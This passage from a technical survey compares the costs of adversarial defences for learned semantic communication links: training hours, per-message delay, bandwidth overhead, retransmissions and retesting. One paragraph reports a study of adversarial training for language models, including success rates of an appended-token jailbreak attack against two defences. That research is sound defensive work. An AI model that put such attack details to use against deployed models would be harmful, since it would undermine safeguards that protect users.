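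There is a little evidence that one-step training can work on a learned link. Slim and colleagues trained DeepSC with FGSM at the word embeddings, which made it more robust to both FGSM and PGD. However, their PGD attack took only three steps, and they tested only one point of attack.

A designer can also retrain only part of the system, which mainly saves memory and reduces the number of new weights to distribute. It saves less computation if the disturbance enters early, because the search for the disturbance still has to send gradients back through the frozen layers. In a learned link, retraining only the decoder avoids updating the senders, but gives up the protection that a retrained encoder can add.

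The closest test of partial training comes from language models. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) compares a low-rank defence with adversarial training of all parameters. A low-rank defence expresses the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 128 by 128 matrix, one 128 by 4 matrix and one 4 by 128 matrix hold 1,024 numbers instead of 16,384. On one task with very short inputs, an attacker who appended ten chosen tokens succeeded 52 per cent of the time against the low-rank defence and 88 per cent against full training. Both defences had trained on disturbances inside the network, which prepared them poorly for changes to the text. A method that trained directly on attack texts did best. The low-rank defence was no worse than full training on this task, but neither was a good defence. The project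 took roughly 800 hours on graphics processors, far more than a small radio link needs.

### Measured training times

Few studies of learned links report how long adversarial training takes. Slim and colleagues give the number of rounds and the batch size, but not the running time, hardware or energy use.

Nan and colleagues report training times for their image link on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. Training the link without attacks took about 3 hours, training the SemAdv generator took another 3, and adversarial training took 4 more, so the defended link took about 10 hours instead of 3. These times apparently cover all three of their image collections together. The researchers also needed a trained copy of the 2021 generator, and it is unclear whether the 10 hours include training it.

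A generator takes a lot of computation to train but little to use. Each batch in SemMixed is either clean or attacked, and producing a disturbance takes only a forward run through a small network, so a batch needs little more computation than one ordinary pass. Five-step PGD training of the same length as the original training could have taken up to 21 hours. But PGD searches for weaknesses in the current weights, while SemMixed's generators stay fixed as the link changes, so SemMixed uses less computation but trains against a less demanding attack.

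Nan and colleagues do not report energy use either. At its rated 350 watts, the card would use about 2.5 kilowatt-hours over the 7 extra hours, not counting the rest of the computer. Training needed 3 GB of graphics memory. Neither the energy nor the memory is much of an obstacle for a link this small.

### Delay and memory for each message

Adversarial training adds no delay once the link is in service. Nan and colleagues' encoder and decoder process 10,000 images in 5.6 seconds with or without the defence. This is an average of 0.56 milliseconds per image, though a single image may take longer.

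Tahenni and colleagues nevertheless list adversarial training at 8.3 milliseconds per message and their own four-part defence at 4.7, and conclude that adversarial training exceeds the 5 milliseconds they allow for urgent traffic. Adversarial training itself cannot add 8.3 milliseconds per message. The figure must include the time taken to run the trained network, or a larger network than the one it replaced, so the comparison does not show that adversarial training is slower.

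The 4.7-millisecond delay is for an RTX 3080 card at a base station and applies only to flagged messages. Because 3.8 per cent of clean messages are flagged by mistake, false alarms add an average of 0.18 milliseconds per clean message, but an application with a strict deadline has to plan for the full 4.7.

The stated memory of 50 MB covers the weights but not the knowledge graph's index or the intermediate results. Even for the weights it looks low, because 19.5 million parameters take 78 MB at the usual four bytes each. The graph cleaner checks 1,200 facts per millisecond, so the full graph of 48,200 facts would take about 40 milliseconds. The cleaner accounts for 1.2 milliseconds of the delay, which is enough to check only about 3 per cent of the graph, so the rest would have to be checked between messages.

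Tahenni and colleagues estimate a delay of 21.5 milliseconds and a power draw of 220 milliwatts on a handset, or about 5 millijoules per message. They did not measure either figure. They calculated the delay by multiplying the 4.7 milliseconds measured on a graphics card by the ratio of the two chips' peak speeds. At its peak speed, the graphics card would need only 0.4 milliseconds for the 12.4 billion operations involved, so most of the measured time has other causes, which may not scale with peak speed.

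They therefore propose leaving reconstruction and graph cleaning at the base station, which takes 3.1 milliseconds, and running the other two parts on the handset, which they estimate would take 3.7 milliseconds. The total of 6.8 milliseconds exceeds the 5-millisecond limit, even without the time the two devices need to exchange data.

Repair with a generative model can be much slower. SemRECT searches for a new summary of each message. If the search takes 100 steps, the sender runs the generator forwards and backwards 100 times before it can transmit. SignDeepSC replaces this search with one forward run through its added parts. These have about 967,000 parameters (about 4 MB), 9 per cent of the 10.58 million in the original link. Alhaj and colleagues describe SemRECT's search as computationally demanding but do not time either method.

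Diffusion models are slow because they repair each image over many steps. Zhao and colleagues report that DiffCom-n, an earlier diffusion method, takes about 55 seconds per image when run with all its steps. Simply using fewer steps lowers image quality. Under strong jamming, a shortened version had a Fréchet inception distance about 60 per cent worse than SecDiff's.

Fallahreyhani and colleagues avoid some of this work by doing less repair on lightly damaged images, but their sender still runs two encoders for every image. In their survey of defences, Zhang and colleagues say that generative repair should be interruptible, so that the receiver can use the best result so far when time runs out.

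Defences that vote over many runs also multiply the computation. In the ensemble of Sun and colleagues, an agent with nine incoming messages runs its network on 36 pairs of messages for each decision. With 29 messages and subsets of five, it would need 118,755 runs. With randomized smoothing, a receiver processing 10,000 noisy copies of each image at the speed of Nan and colleagues' link would take 5.6 seconds per image instead of 0.56 milliseconds. By comparison, checking a decoded command against a list of permitted ones takes almost no time.

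### Bandwidth and retransmissions

SignDeepSC's signature adds 16 numbers to the 480 of the main signal, or 3.3 per cent. That understates the cost in two ways.

Sending the signature takes extra power. In their main comparison, Alhaj and colleagues send the signature at an SNR of 20 dB and the main signal at 12 dB. If both channels have the same noise, each number in the signature needs 6.3 times as much power as one in the main signal, and the signature raises the transmitted energy by 21 per cent. A weaker signature saves energy but makes the receiver more likely to get the order of positions wrong. The receiver worked out the right order more than 99 per cent of the time at 18 dB, at least 94 per cent above 10 dB, and only 54 per cent at 0 dB.

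Authentication requires sending a signature, which takes 256 bits with a 128-bit tag. At one bit per transmitted number, the signature adds 53 per cent to the main signal, and an error-correcting code would add more.

Fallahreyhani and colleagues keep the bandwidth constant by giving each of their two encoders half of the channel uses. The extra protection therefore adds no traffic, but each encoder has to fit its version of the image into half the space.

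For a validator, the extra traffic depends on false rejections. Suppose it rejects 1 per cent of honest messages and the sender repeats each one until it passes. If rejections are independent, a message needs on average

1 + 0.01 + 0.01² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.01) = 1.0101

transmissions, so traffic rises by 1.01 per cent. At a rejection rate of 10 per cent, the rate at which Melacci and colleagues set their threshold, it rises by 11 per cent.

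Only the repeated messages are delayed. If one message in a hundred is repeated and a repeat takes 20 milliseconds, the average delay grows by 0.2 milliseconds, but each repeated message arrives at least 20 milliseconds late. The sender also has to keep every message until the receiver confirms it.

The validator is more likely to reject part of a large message. If an image has 20 blocks and the validator rejects each with a probability of 1 per cent, 18 per cent of images have at least one rejected block. Repeating only the rejected blocks adds about 1 per cent to the traffic, while repeating the whole image adds 22 per cent.

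A message that breaks a rule every time it is sent uses up all its repeats and never gets through. If 1 per cent of messages do this and the limit is five repeats, traffic rises by 5 per cent. An attacker can increase traffic far more by disturbing every transmission. If the validator catches 90 per cent of the false outputs, the sender transmits each message ten times on average before the receiver accepts a false one. A limit on repeats prevents this congestion, but messages that reach the limit are lost.

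### The costs side by side

The table lists these costs beside the clean cost. A dash means the study gives no figure or the cost does not apply.

| Defence | Cost before use | Cost per message | Change without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training at the word embeddings (Slim and colleagues) | Up to 7 passes per batch | None | BLEU-1 falls by 0.086 |
| PGD training at the semantic encoder's output (Slim and colleagues) | Fewer than 7 passes per batch | None | BLEU-1 falls by 0.26 |
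| Ten-step PGD training (Alhaj and colleagues) | Up to 12 passes per batch | None | BLEU-4 falls from 0.739 to 0.659 |
| SemMixed (Nan and colleagues) | About 7 extra hours, RTX 3090 | None | – |
| SignDeepSC (Alhaj and colleagues) | Training of the added parts | 3.3% more numbers, 9% more parameters | BLEU-4 rises from 0.739 to 0.833 |
| SemRECT (version built by Alhaj and colleagues) | Training of generator and calibrator | A new search for each sentence | BLEU-4 rises from 0.739 to 0.764 |
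| Cross-layer defence (Tahenni and colleagues) | – | 4.7 ms if flagged, 50 MB, RTX 3080 | PESQ falls by 0.05 on clean messages flagged by mistake |
| Validator with 1% false rejections (calculated) | Writing the rules | 1.01% more traffic | 1% of messages delayed |

Only the three rows from Alhaj and colleagues can be ranked by their effect on the clean score, because they use the same link, text, channel and metric. SignDeepSC ranks best and adversarial training worst. The ranking was the same over a fading channel, where adversarial training lowered the clean score by 13 per cent. The rows from Slim and colleagues can be compared with each other but not with these, because they use a different metric and SNR.

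The times cannot be ranked, because the seven hours on one card and the 4.7 milliseconds on another cover different work on different networks, one for images and one for speech. The number of passes per batch does not depend on the hardware, but converting it to hours requires the time of one ordinary pass, which neither Slim nor Alhaj and their colleagues provide.

### Retraining and testing again

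A designer must repeat part of this work when the channel, the task or the attack changes. A new channel changes both the noise the decoder must handle and the disturbances that harm it. A new task changes the loss, and therefore the directions in which the link is weakest. Settings that worked for the old task may fail, as they did for Slim and colleagues' sentiment classifiers. A new attack may require a new generator as well as new weights.

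Some changes of channel after training are harmless, but others reduce performance. Alhaj and colleagues trained SignDeepSC only on a fading channel, and it did better on one without fading. Tahenni and colleagues tested their defence on a type of fading not used in training. Speech quality under attack was 2.9 on the PESQ scale, below the level they require for intelligible speech, compared with 3.2 to 3.8 on the channels used in training.

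Liu and colleagues argue that adversarial training is impractical for a working system because operators cannot interrupt it to retrain, and they designed SemRECT as a module that operators can add to a running link. But engineers can retrain a copy while the original stays in service, which limits the interruption to the switch to the new weights. If the encoder has changed, both ends must switch together, because an old decoder may misread the new signals. The devices can avoid interrupting service by keeping both sets of weights until each side confirms the change.

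Sending out the weights takes a modest amount of data for small links. Nan and colleagues' decoder takes up about 3.2 MB, so updating 10,000 receivers requires sending 32 GB. Alhaj and colleagues' link would take about 42 MB per device, or 420 GB for 10,000 devices.

Testing can take more computation than ordinary training. Attacking 1,000 images with 20 random starts of 100 steps each requires 2 million passes of one image through the link. Ordinary training on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 requires 10 million passes at the maximum of 200 rounds that Nan and colleagues allow. If the attack also averages each step over 100 channel draws, as a thorough radio test should, the test requires 200 million passes, 20 times as many as the training.

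Proofs also become invalid when the weights change. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* reports that VSCAN took a median of about 10 seconds per property with one verifier and 12 with the other, on an A100 graphics card. PGD took a median of about 60 seconds because it ran until its time limit whenever it found no error. VSCAN's main test used 30 properties per image. If each took 10 seconds, checking 10,000 images would take one card 35 days after every retraining, and many properties would remain unresolved.

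A validator's rules usually still apply when the channel changes. For example, a valve accepts values from 0 to 100 per cent however the command arrives. The rules need editing when the task changes, which is quick for a list of commands but requires an expert for rules about objects in a scene. Detectors that compare a signal with its usual statistics, like trained networks, need updating when the channel changes. The operator has to measure those statistics again, using traffic known to be free of attacks.
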